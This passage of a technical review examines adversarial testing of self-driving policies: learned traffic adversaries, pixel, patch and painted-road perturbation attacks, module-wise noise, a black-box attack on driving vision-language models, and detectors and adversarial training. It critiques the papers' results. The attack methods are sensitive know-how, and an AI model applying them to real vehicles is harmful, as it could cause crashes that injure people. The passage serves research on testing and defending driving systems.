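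- ramming: −13.8 − 0.05 × 15 = −14.6
- cutting in: −6.9 − 0.40 × 15 = −12.9
- carrying on: −15.

The adversary now learns to cut in, but only when $M$ is between about 11.5 and 19.7. Below that range it does best by driving normally, and above it the adversary goes back to ramming. If the driving policy were safer, so that the cut-in hit it in only 30% of attempts, no value of $M$ would make the cut-in the best choice. This problem arises because the outcomes are uncertain. When each sequence of actions either always or never causes a crash, a large penalty makes the search return the most probable sequence that causes one.

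Hao and colleagues estimate plausibility from recorded human driving. They first train a model to imitate it, using a learned critic as the reward. They then pay the adversary a bonus for acting like this model:

$$R_t = R_{\text{adv},t} + 0.02 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{25 - KL_t}{25},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

$KL_t$ measures how much the adversary's probabilities for its next action differ from the human model's. The bonus is at most 0.02 per step, but over 100 steps it can add up to 2, twice the reward for a collision.

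In 2,000 simulations with each adversary, the bonus reduced the share ending in a collision with the tested car from 63% to 42%. When Hao and colleagues sorted the collisions into ten types, the three least natural types no longer occurred. The adversary still accelerated at up to 6.3 m/s², three times the maximum in normal traffic. The claimed overall gain of 44% comes from a weighted sum of the rewards for attack and naturalness. With equal weights, their published rewards give a similar gain on the highway but a loss of about 12% at intersections, where they report a gain of 1%.

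Hard limits on the actions are simpler. Ul Haq and colleagues limit changes in the front car's throttle to a tenth of the full range per step, keep pedestrian speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s, and add constraints to stop pedestrians from running into the ego vehicle. These restrictions are meant to keep behaviour physically possible, but not necessarily likely. A car can still ram another without exceeding limits of this kind.

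A fault rule deals with ramming directly by counting only collisions that the ego vehicle could and should have avoided. The swerve in the example then earns nothing, so the cut-in scores higher without any tuning. However, fault is hard to judge automatically. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) take their rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of careful driving. An adversary that enters a junction first has the right of way, and the ego vehicle fails if it doesn't yield. But they use the rule only to report results, so the adversary can still earn a reward for a collision that was its own fault.

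### Adjustable strength

Guo and colleagues' system, ExamPPO, trains one adversary that can attack more or less strongly. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The adversary observes the positions, speeds and headings of nearby cars, together with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The same number sets the balance in its reward:

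$$r = \sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}} + \omega_p\,r_{\text{penalty}} + \omega_c\,r_{\text{collision}}$$

The attack term $r_{\text{adv}}$ rewards the adversary for staying near the tested car, slowing it down, braking hard close to it and blocking its path. The efficiency term $r_{\text{eff}}$ rewards normal progress. At 10% of maximum strength, the attack term has a weight of 0.16 and the efficiency term 0.99, and at 90% these weights are reversed. The penalty term discourages leaving the road. Before weighting, the collision term subtracts 1 point for a collision at strengths up to 30% and adds 1 point above that.

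The tests took place in highway-env, a simple simulator that gives planners object positions instead of camera images. At a junction without traffic lights, the three tested planners crashed in these shares of drives:

| Strength | Rule-based planner | PPO planner | PPO planner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 70% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
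| 90% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The control works, but it is coarser than the continuous scale suggests. Nearly all of the increase happens between 30% and 70%, probably in part because the collision reward changes sign there. At 70% and above, every planner fails almost every time, so the test can't be used to compare them.

Guo and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that memory makes a planner more robust. The rule-based planner crashed less often than the one with memory at each of the three lower strengths and completed more drives. The PPO planner's 44% collision rate is also doubtful, because the rate is 96% in a separate comparison, apparently with the same planner, junction and strength. Under the fault rule, the planner was to blame in only 70% of those drives, so in at least a quarter of them it collided without being at fault.

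The attacks were much less effective where lanes merge, and the rule-based planner still completed 84% of its drives there at the highest attack strength. One likely reason is that this adversary can't steer and can only slow down, cruise or speed up. That is enough to block a junction but leaves fewer ways to obstruct a merging car.

Yang and colleagues derive a difficulty scale from the adversary's training. They save the adversary at regular intervals, then pick saved versions whose average rewards are evenly spaced. These versions drive in simulated traffic, and another network learns to reproduce their actions given the situation and a difficulty between 0 and 1. In CARLA, against a car trained partly by reinforcement learning, the adversary barely disturbed the car at difficulty 0.2, cut in sharply at 0.5 and caused a collision at 0.8.

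These are mostly single illustrated drives, with no collision rate for each level. The method also assumes that a half-trained adversary is a milder version of the final one, but it may just be clumsier. A car that wanders at random could be easy for one driving policy and hard for another, so equal steps in the adversary's reward against one car may not be equal steps in difficulty for another.

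### Learned tests against random ones

Random actions are a natural baseline for a learned adversary because they need no training. The best comparison of the two on an end-to-end driving policy comes from Ul Haq and colleagues' MORLOT method and a later attempt to replicate its results.

Earlier methods searched for a single kind of failure. Ul Haq and colleagues mention two of them. In 2021, Sharif and Marijan generated driving tests with deep reinforcement learning and reused them to retrain the tested policy. DeepCollision learned to configure the ego vehicle's surroundings to make it crash. MORLOT searches for six kinds of failure in the same run: leaving the lane, hitting a vehicle, hitting a pedestrian, hitting a fixed object, failing to arrive in time, and breaking a traffic rule.

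For each kind of failure, MORLOT keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step it updates the entry by Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.01\,\big[r + 0.9 \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. For most failures, the reward $r$ is one divided by the remaining distance to the failure, and 1,000,000 once it happens. For example, if an entry is 0, the reward is 2, and the best entry for the next state is 3, the new value is 0.01 × (2 + 2.7) = 0.047. Among the failures it hasn't yet found, MORLOT picks the one that just received the highest reward and uses that failure's table to choose its next action. It also acts at random, at every step at first and in 10% of steps after 48 minutes.

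Ul Haq and colleagues tested the 2021 version of TransFuser, a camera-and-lidar network, on three roads in CARLA. The adversary controlled the car in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the light. In ten four-hour runs per road, MORLOT made TransFuser hit another vehicle in every run on the straight road and the left turn, and in two runs on the right turn. Random testing and two evolutionary algorithms never caused such a collision. The evolutionary algorithms found no more types of failure than random testing, which is consistent with the concern about searching whole sequences.

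Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced much of MORLOT's lead to a setting in the code. For MORLOT, a collision counted whenever the simulator's collision sensor reported one. For random testing, it counted only if the calculated distance fell to zero, and in most collisions the distance stayed slightly above zero. They ran random testing with both ways of counting, 20 times per road. The average numbers of failures per run were:

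| Road | MORLOT | Random, sensors counted | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When failures were counted the same way for both methods, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly on any road, either in how many of the six failures they found or in how quickly. Random testing now hit the car in front too, on average 9.2 times per run on the left turn. Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun the evolutionary algorithms, so it is unclear whether the same setting had worsened their results.

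They found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. First, its states contained exact positions and speeds, so it almost never met the same state twice, and a table entry is useful only if its state comes up again. Second, after finding the easy failures, MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to make TransFuser hit fixed objects. TransFuser almost never hit one, but the reward was high because some object was usually nearby.

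Giamattei and colleagues then trained an adversary with the single goal of making TransFuser hit the car in front. They replaced the table with a deep Q-network, which estimates $Q$ with a neural network and can therefore generalise to similar states. In 20 runs per road, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Q-learning with a table was no better than random testing on any of the three roads, even with this single goal.

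The left turn shows that rewarding an adversary for closeness can teach it the wrong behaviour. The deep Q-network learned to steer the front car back towards TransFuser, which earned a small reward at every step for reducing the distance but rarely caused a collision. Random actions mostly cancelled out, so the front car went straight until it hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane.

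TransFuser failed in much the same way on all three roads. The front car stopped partly in its lane, usually after hitting an obstacle, and TransFuser drove into it. A few scripted tests with a badly parked car might have exposed the same weakness without training an adversary.

### Adversarial traffic in camera images

A policy trained on real photographs may fail in CARLA just because the images look artificial. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (December 2025) presented a test platform that simulates traffic and generates realistic camera images from it with a diffusion-based model. The tested policy plans a path from these images, the simulator moves the car, and the image model generates the next views. They tested two end-to-end policies, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 recorded traffic segments, using the policies' published weights.

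Geng and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning because they consider such adversaries too dependent on the scenes they trained in. Their platform runs each segment twice. In the first run, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded motion and the platform saves the ego vehicle's path. A network trained on real traffic then proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, and the platform scores each path $\tau_i$ by

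$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau_i) = p_i \cdot \big(\gamma^{\,t_c - 1}\big)^{w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J(\tau_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the path's predicted probability, $t_c$ the time step at which it would hit the saved path, and $J$ a measure of jerky motion. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so earlier collisions score higher. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, $w_c = 1$ and both paths are smooth. A path with a probability of 0.30 that collides at step 20 scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.05 that collides at step 5 scores 0.04, so the platform prefers the likelier path. In the second run, the vehicle follows the chosen path whatever the ego vehicle does. The adversary is thus tailored to each driving policy but doesn't react to it.

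Both policies did much worse in the second run:

| Measure | UniAD, recorded traffic | UniAD, adversarial | VAD, recorded traffic | VAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| PDMS | 0.721 | 0.430 | 0.674 | 0.446 |
| Route completed | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |

The driving score here is the average PDMS multiplied by the share of the route completed, so it isn't comparable with Bench2Drive's. It fell by 48% for UniAD and 45% for VAD. Collisions account for most of the drop, and both policies stayed in the drivable area about as well as before.

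The generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.9, against 14.3 and 15.7 for two earlier generators using the same number of generation steps. This measure compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. UniAD's object detection score was 18.5 on the generated images, against 37.9 on the real photographs, but it recognised the drivable area almost as well as in real images (63.1 against 69.2). Geng and colleagues describe the gap between generated and real images as minimal on most perception measures, which is fair for the road surface but not for other vehicles.

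This weakness makes the crashes harder to explain. Both runs used generated images, so poor images alone can't explain the difference between them. Poor images could still make the second run harder, because detecting a nearby car matters more when that car is on a collision course. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than image quality, but their evidence is one illustrated case. Running a planner with exact object positions through the same adversarial segments would help separate the two causes. It would also show how many collisions a driver could have avoided, which the platform doesn't check.

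## Gradient-based perturbation attacks on driving policies

Geng and colleagues altered the camera images by changing the traffic, whereas a perturbation attack alters only the images, often by too little for a person to notice. An attacker who has the network's weights usually computes the perturbation with projected gradient descent, keeping every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attacks on driving policies differ mainly in which error they try to increase and how many images a single perturbation has to work on.

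### What an attack maximises

For a network that outputs a steering angle $m(x)$ from an image $x$, the simplest target is the angle itself. The attacker looks for a change $\tau$ that solves

$$\max_\tau \; d\,\big(m(x+\tau) - m(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tau\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is 1 to push the steering right and −1 to push it left. This requires no correct answer, because the reference is the network's own output on the unaltered image. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, counted an attack as successful if the angle moved by more than a threshold, whether or not the car would have broken a traffic rule.

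A planner such as UniAD outputs a path, so the attacker can instead maximise the average distance between the planned positions $p_t$ and those of a safe path $p^*_t$, such as the one the human driver took:

$$\max_\tau \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|p_t(x+\tau) - p^*_t\big\|$$

A third option is to raise the loss of an inner module, such as the one that detects vehicles. This changes the plan only if later modules depend on what the attack corrupted.

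A perturbation made for one image can exploit every detail of that image, but the attacker needs a new one for the next frame. A universal perturbation is a single pattern for many images, found by optimising the sum of the objective over all of them. A printed patch must also work on many images, but it can alter only the part of the view it covers. That area grows and moves as the car approaches.

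### Attacks on steering networks

Early attacks altered each image separately. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), computing one altered image took about 5 seconds on average for one network and 25 for another, far too slow for a moving car. One of its examples changes a steering angle from −4.25° to −2.25°, a relative error of 47% but a difference of only two degrees.

In *Adversarial Driving* (2021), Wu, Yunas and colleagues made the attack fast enough to run on an ordinary processor while a simulated car drove. They had full access to the network, a simple camera-only model they had trained themselves. Its steering output ranges from −1 to 1. At strength $\varepsilon = 1$ (presumably one brightness level out of 255), changes computed separately for each image moved the output by 0.478 on average over 800 attacks. A universal pattern of the same strength moved it by 0.111, and random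 noise moved it by 0.002.

Making the universal pattern stronger hardly helped:

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | Average shift, random noise | Average shift, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.1294 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.1131 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 |

Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger pattern pushes some images further in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction. Noise keeps getting more effective as $\varepsilon$ increases, so the pattern's advantage shrinks from a factor of 55 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to less than 5 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

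The attacks also worked in closed loop, on roads without traffic. The per-image attack drove the car out of its lane within a few seconds, while the universal one made it hard to control in sharp corners. (The paper's conclusion credits both effects to the universal attack, evidently a slip.)

### Steering and speed at once

An attack that only steers leaves the car free to brake. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *UniAda*, looked for a universal pattern that turns the steering to the right and makes the car accelerate at the same time. They had full access to three networks and tested them in open loop, on 14 recordings of 15 to 66 frames each. For each output $i$ and frame $x$, the attack lowers the loss

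$$L_i(x,\tau) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(m_i(x+\tau) - m_i(x)\big)\Big)$$

with $\beta = 2$. The loss flattens as the error grows, so frames that the pattern already diverts count for less and the search concentrates on the others.

The search minimises a weighted sum of the two losses over the whole recording. Fixed weights tend to favour whichever output is easier to disturb, so UniAda adjusts them during the search. It compares how far each loss has fallen from its starting value and gives more weight to the one that has fallen less. If the steering loss is at 95% of its initial value and the acceleration loss at 85%, their ratios to the mean of 90% are 1.056 and 0.944. UniAda raises these ratios to the tenth power, which gives 1.72 and 0.56, and adjusts the weights until steering's contribution to the gradient is 1.72 times the average and acceleration's is 0.56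 times. Roughly the opposite happened when Jiao and colleagues let EvaDrive learn its own weights, which drifted towards the easy objectives.

Compared with equal weights, the adjustment raised the average steering error by 7.0° on one network, CILRS, and by 3.0° and 0.46° on the other two. On CILRS it added almost nothing to the speed error, but on MotionTransformer it raised that error from 1.1 to 11.0 km/h. The full results were:

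| Network | Recordings | Largest pixel change (of 255) | Average steering error | Average speed error | Frames with a steering error above 3.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 96.3% |
| CILR | Simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 90.5% |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 5 | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h | 33.5% |

The speed errors are acceleration outputs converted to km/h. No car actually sped up, because the recordings run on regardless.

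The attack was much weaker on real recordings, even with larger pixel changes. Zhang, Keung and colleagues point out that MotionTransformer also receives optical flow (the apparent motion between frames), which they left unaltered. But they tested MotionTransformer only on real recordings and the other two networks only on simulated ones, so the results can't show whether the second input or the real images weakened the attack.

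UniAda's patterns are also "universal" only in a narrow sense. UniAda computes a new pattern for every recording and is evaluated on the same frames used to optimise the pattern, so a pattern computed for one street might have no effect on another.

UniAda caused a 29.2° error on CILRS, against 16.6° for an iterative per-image attack and 1.0° for FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. But the best per-image change is always at least as strong as a universal one of the same size, because the attacker could use the universal pattern on every image. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the per-image attack was four times as strong as the universal one. UniAda searched through each recording 250 times, so its lead probably reflects a better search, and its comparison understates what per-image attacks can do.

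### Paint and billboards

Altering every pixel requires access to the camera's signal, so researchers also optimised patterns that could be placed on the road for the camera to see. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) added black lines to the road surface in CARLA and summed the steering output over all frames in which the lines were visible. The lines were highly effective in some situations, such as right turns, and less so on straight roads. They produced network activity resembling that from entirely different training scenes.

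Their follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), used Bayesian optimisation to find physical patterns that caused lane violations and crashes in CARLA. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier simulations to select the next pattern to test, and it doesn't need the network's gradient. The method is practical here because physical patterns have few enough parameters.

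Three later attacks, DeepBillboard, PhysGAN and DeepManeuver, put the pattern on roadside billboards. Zhang, Keung and colleagues object that these attacks affect only steering, need a billboard in view and are easy for people to spot. They compared UniAda with DeepBillboard and DeepManeuver but let those two attacks alter the whole image, so UniAda's better scores aren't evidence that it would beat them on an actual billboard.

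### Noise between the modules

UniAD's stages pass learned features to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, attacked these features as well as the images. If $Q_i$ is what one module passes to the next, the attack replaces it with

$$Q_i^{\text{adv}} = Q_i + N_i$$

and uses gradients to find noise $N_i$, within a size limit, that changes the final decision. They optimised the noise for each batch of recorded data and measured the planned path's error and collision rate in open loop. By their account, this attack outperformed earlier ones.

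The attacker in this experiment must know the network's weights and be able to write into its memory while it runs. Anyone who can do that could simply replace the planned path, so the attack is a far-fetched threat to a real car. It is more useful for finding which connections between modules are fragile and for making difficult training data.

### From a wrong frame to a crash

Nearly all of these results are errors on single frames, and a car can survive a surprising number of them. Suppose it drives at 10 m/s down the middle of a straight lane, and an attack turns its front wheels 5° too far. With 2.7 metres between the axles, its heading changes at

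$$\frac{10}{2.7}\tan 5^\circ \approx 0.32 \text{ radians per second}$$

At 20 frames per second, one bad frame turns the car by about 1° and moves it sideways by less than a centimetre. The next frame shows the road at a slight angle, and the network steers back.

If the error persists, the sideways movement grows with the square of time. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, which it would use up in about 0.7 seconds. The attack therefore has to succeed in about 15 consecutive frames, while the view keeps changing and the car's growing offset gives the network a stronger signal to correct.

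The controller also usually smooths the planned path, and real wheels can't change angle instantly, so a path that bends for a single frame may hardly move them. But a network that carries information from frame to frame can also carry an error forward, and an error just before a sharp corner leaves less room to recover.

For this reason, *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* argues that researchers should follow an attack through planning and control to the car's actions. Open-loop path error is a particularly poor substitute, because displacement did not correlate significantly with driving score in the comparison in the first section.

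### TransFuser and InterFuser in closed loop

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on two stronger policies, TransFuser and InterFuser, driving in traffic. The attacks targeted only the camera images, not the lidar data. The attacker could not see the networks' weights or query the networks, so none of the attacks followed the driving policy's gradient.

One attack simulates the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another simulates the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference. Neither uses gradients. The third adds "ghost objects" through small pixel changes, which are prepared from previously collected data and designed to fool object detectors. Sahu and colleagues allow attackers to optimise on a surrogate model, but they don't say whether this attack uses a surrogate's gradients.

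The policies drove a single 1,130-metre route in CARLA. With every frame under attack, and the strongest setting of each attack, the results were:

| Attack | TransFuser: driving score | Route completed | Infractions | InterFuser: driving score | Route completed | Infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | None | 74.2 | 74% | None |
| Blur | 0.1 | 65% | 11 collisions, 3 red lights | 1.5 | 9% | 2 collisions, 1 red light |
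| Ghost objects | 5.4 | 100% | 5 collisions, 1 red light | 50 | 100% | 1 collision |
| Interference | 0.3 | 0.3% | None | 60 | 100% | 1 collision |

Quite different failures can produce a score near zero. Under blur, TransFuser kept driving and hit eleven things, while under interference it left its lane and got stuck after about three metres.

Blur also fits the argument about persistence. TransFuser scored 0.1 when blur affected every frame, 18 when it affected every fourth frame and 36 when it affected every eleventh. InterFuser scored 1.5, 26 and 70. Intermittent blur didn't push either car out of its lane. With every fourth frame blurred, TransFuser's average distance from the lane centre was 0.13 metres, compared with 0.23 metres without an attack and 1.47 metres under constant blur, but it still had three collisions. One possible explanation is that the policy can easily correct steering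 errors when it receives a clean frame, while a moment's delay in braking behind another car is harder to make up.

The other two attacks show no such order. Weak ghost objects damaged TransFuser far more when they appeared in every fourth frame (a score of 1.1) than in every frame (23.4). Sahu and colleagues conclude that ghost objects do more damage as the permitted pixel change grows, but this holds in only three of their six comparisons. Two show no difference, and in one the larger change did less damage. Under interference, InterFuser scored a perfect 100 in three of nine settings, higher than its score without an attack.

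Each setting appears to have been run only once, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator is partly random. One collision with a vehicle cuts the score by 40%, so moderate differences between settings mean very little. The collapse under constant blur is too large to attribute to chance. The claim that distorting about two frames a second is enough to cause crashes has much weaker support, because one run without distortion can't show how often the car would have crashed on that route anyway.

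### Driving models that use language

Driving systems built on vision-language models may interpret a scene in words before choosing an action, which gives an attacker another target. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute model to create images that disrupt the chain of reasoning from perception to decision. One part of the attack introduces misleading descriptions at the lower levels of that chain, and another steers the model towards a dangerous interpretation of the whole scene.

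They report success on several models and on real vehicles. But a wrong description, like a steering error, matters only if it changes the car's actions for long enough. For example, a model might mistake a parked van for a moving one and still correctly slow down.

### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, turned the noise between modules into a training method, MA²T, for UniAD and VAD. In outline, it solves

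$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{N} \sum_k w_k L_k(x, N; \theta)\Big]$$

where $L_k$ is the loss of module $k$ and the noise $N$ stays within a size limit. The noise aims to raise the combined loss, and the network's weights $\theta$ change to lower it. The module weights $w_k$ adapt during training so that no single task dominates.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the trained networks in open loop on nuScenes using white-box attacks and attacks transferred from other networks. Surviving an attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attack was poorly optimised against the trained network.

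The cost in ordinary driving is unknown, because there is no closed-loop score for the trained networks on clean images.

InterFuser's safety controller, which can overrule the network's plan, may also work as a defence. Sahu and colleagues credit it with InterFuser's smaller losses under attack. But the controller made the car slow and prone to unnecessary stops, so even without an attack the car ran out of time after completing 74% of the route. TransFuser, which has no such controller, finished the route without an infraction.

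Sahu and colleagues trained a detector, AD², that works without changing the driving network. It compares the views from three cameras with one another and with the previous frame. AD² has 1.1 million weights, takes 0.16 milliseconds per check and correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of the three attacks. CyberDet, an earlier detector with 23.5 million weights, got 98.1% right.

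AD²'s perfect result depends on training with the same three attacks. Detectors based on kernel PCA, a method that looks for departures from normal images, recognised blur but couldn't tell ghost objects from clean images, and their overall accuracy was about 40%. A new kind of attack might get past AD² just as easily, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works.

The detector's practical use depends on how often it raises false alarms. It raised none on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%. At 20 checks per second, that would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds, and a car that stopped each time would be useless in traffic. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but they haven't built one, so they have no driving score with the detector in use.

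## How evolutionary search relates to gradient attacks

Projected gradient descent on an image computes a gradient by backpropagation, while an evolutionary search over traffic scenarios runs simulations and keeps the variants that did best. One kind of evolutionary algorithm, the evolution strategy, also follows a gradient, which it estimates from outcomes. This link helps to explain when each method is the better choice and why the number of parameters matters so much.

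### The gradient in an evolution strategy

Let $f(x)$ be the outcome of a simulation with parameters $x$, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash. An evolution strategy tests random variants $x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets how far the variants spread. Their average outcome is a smoothed version of $f$:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

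The gradient of this smoothed function is

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

To see why, write the average as an integral over the tested points $z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, which have the density $p(z \mid x)$:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz$$

Only the density depends on $x$, so we need to differentiate the density but not $f$. For normal noise, the density's gradient is $p(z \mid x)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2 = p(z \mid x)\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. Substituting this into the integral gives the formula.

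Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, built a family of algorithms on the general form of this argument. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used the version with normal noise to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each generation runs $n$ simulations and makes the update

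$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

with a step size $\alpha$. To reduce noise, they test every $\varepsilon$ together with $-\varepsilon$. Each pair then measures a slope in a random direction by comparing the outcomes on either side of $x$. CMA-ES moves its mean in much the same way, but weights each variant by its rank instead of its raw fitness.

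The policy gradient comes from the same argument, but it adds noise to the actions at every step of a drive, whereas an evolution strategy adds noise to the parameters once per drive. Salimans and colleagues point out that the policy gradient's variance therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the evolution strategy's does not. This difference helps only if the same parameters govern the whole drive, as a network's weights do. If a scenario has separate parameters for each moment, a longer drive also adds parameters to search.

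Genetic algorithms with crossover can't be read as gradient estimators in this way. As Wierstra and colleagues explain, the argument requires a probability distribution whose logarithm can be differentiated with respect to its parameters. A genetic algorithm keeps a list of individual scenarios. In the earlier cut-in example, crossover combined scenario B's gap of 15 metres with scenario D's speed of 12 m/s, so the child differed from B by 5 m/s and from D by 10 metres. The algorithm did not step from a single point $x$, so there was no smoothed function whose slope the step could estimate. Selection still favours fitter scenarios, and crossover can also reach combinations that the slope around either parent would not lead to.

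### A crash with no slope

Suppose a scenario has one parameter $x$, a crash occurs whenever $x$ exceeds 1, and the search starts at $x = 0$. A tiny change in $x$ from there never causes a crash, so the true gradient of the crash outcome is zero, and an optimiser that relied on it would not move.

The smoothed function does have a slope there. Its value is $\phi(1/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution:

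| $\sigma$ | Share of variants that crash | Slope of the smoothed function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | Less than 1 in $10^{23}$ | Practically zero |

With $\sigma = 1$, about 16 of 100 variants crash, and their average $\varepsilon$ is about 1.53. The estimate is therefore 0.16 × 1.53, or about 0.24, so the search moves to the right. With $\sigma = 0.1$, in practice no variant reaches the crash, and the evolution strategy makes no more progress than the gradient method.

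Even $\sigma = 0.5$ is risky with few simulations. In a generation of 20, there is a 63% chance that none crashes, which makes the estimate exactly zero. At $\sigma = 1$, that chance is only 3%. But the noise can also be too wide. At $\sigma = 2$, the slope falls to 0.18, and the search can no longer locate exactly where the crashes begin. Wierstra and colleagues note that locating an optimum precisely requires a small $\sigma$, but the basic updates grow erratic as $\sigma$ shrinks because the formula divides by it.

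A graded fitness function, such as the smallest distance between vehicles, removes much of the difficulty. If the simulation returns how close $x$ came to 1 instead of a yes or no, the true slope at 0 is 1, and both methods move in the right direction from the start. The choice of fitness function can therefore matter as much as the choice of optimiser.

### The price of more parameters

Backpropagation computes the slope for every parameter in a single backward pass. An evolution strategy has to work it out from random directions, and in a large space nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the true gradient. If $f$ is roughly linear near $x$, and the search tests $n$ mirrored pairs in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

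$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}$$

A cosine of 1 is a perfect direction and 0 a useless one. The table applies the formula to three search spaces and assumes 40 seconds per simulation, as with AutoFuzz:

| Search space | Parameters | Cosine after 100 simulations | Simulations for a cosine of 0.5 | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario the size of AutoFuzz's right turn | 26 | 0.81 | 18 | 12 minutes |
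| Four cars, 80 steps, two controls each | 640 | 0.27 | About 430 | 4.7 hours |
| Colour image of 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 0.016 | About 131,000 | 61 days |

This is the computation needed for a single update, and a search needs many updates. Searching without gradients adds little computation when there are only a few dozen scenario parameters, but it is infeasible for an image if every test requires a full drive. Attacking a single image takes far less computation, because each test runs only the network and takes milliseconds.

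Salimans and colleagues note that some problems have far fewer effective dimensions than parameters, so the number of parameters can exaggerate the difficulty. For example, entering every input of a linear model twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. Similarly, a car that has to brake for two seconds needs roughly the same command at eight consecutive steps, so a search over 640 controls may be easier than one would expect from the table.

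### Attacking an image without its gradient

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues use an estimated gradient in projected gradient descent. The attacker sends noisy copies of an image to the network, estimates the gradient from the returned probabilities, and moves each pixel one step in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The attack is otherwise the same as the white-box version.

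The target was InceptionV3, an image classifier, and the attack had to produce a particular wrong label that the researchers picked at random:

| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

InceptionV3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so 11,550 queries are far too few to estimate the gradient accurately. That many queries are enough for the attack because it can change every pixel a little, and many small steps in directions slightly better than random add up.

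When the attacker receives only a label, the output is a step function, like the crash in the example above. Ilyas and colleagues smooth it by adding random noise to the altered image many times and measuring how highly the classifier ranks the target label on average. This average changes gradually, so it has a slope, but estimating that slope takes over 200 times as many queries.

A driving policy is in one respect an easier target, because it outputs a steering angle or a path instead of only a label. But the attack needs 11,550 queries for one image, and a camera running at 20 frames per second takes almost ten minutes to supply that many frames. The attack would have to run offline on a copy of the policy and produce a pattern that still works when the view changes.

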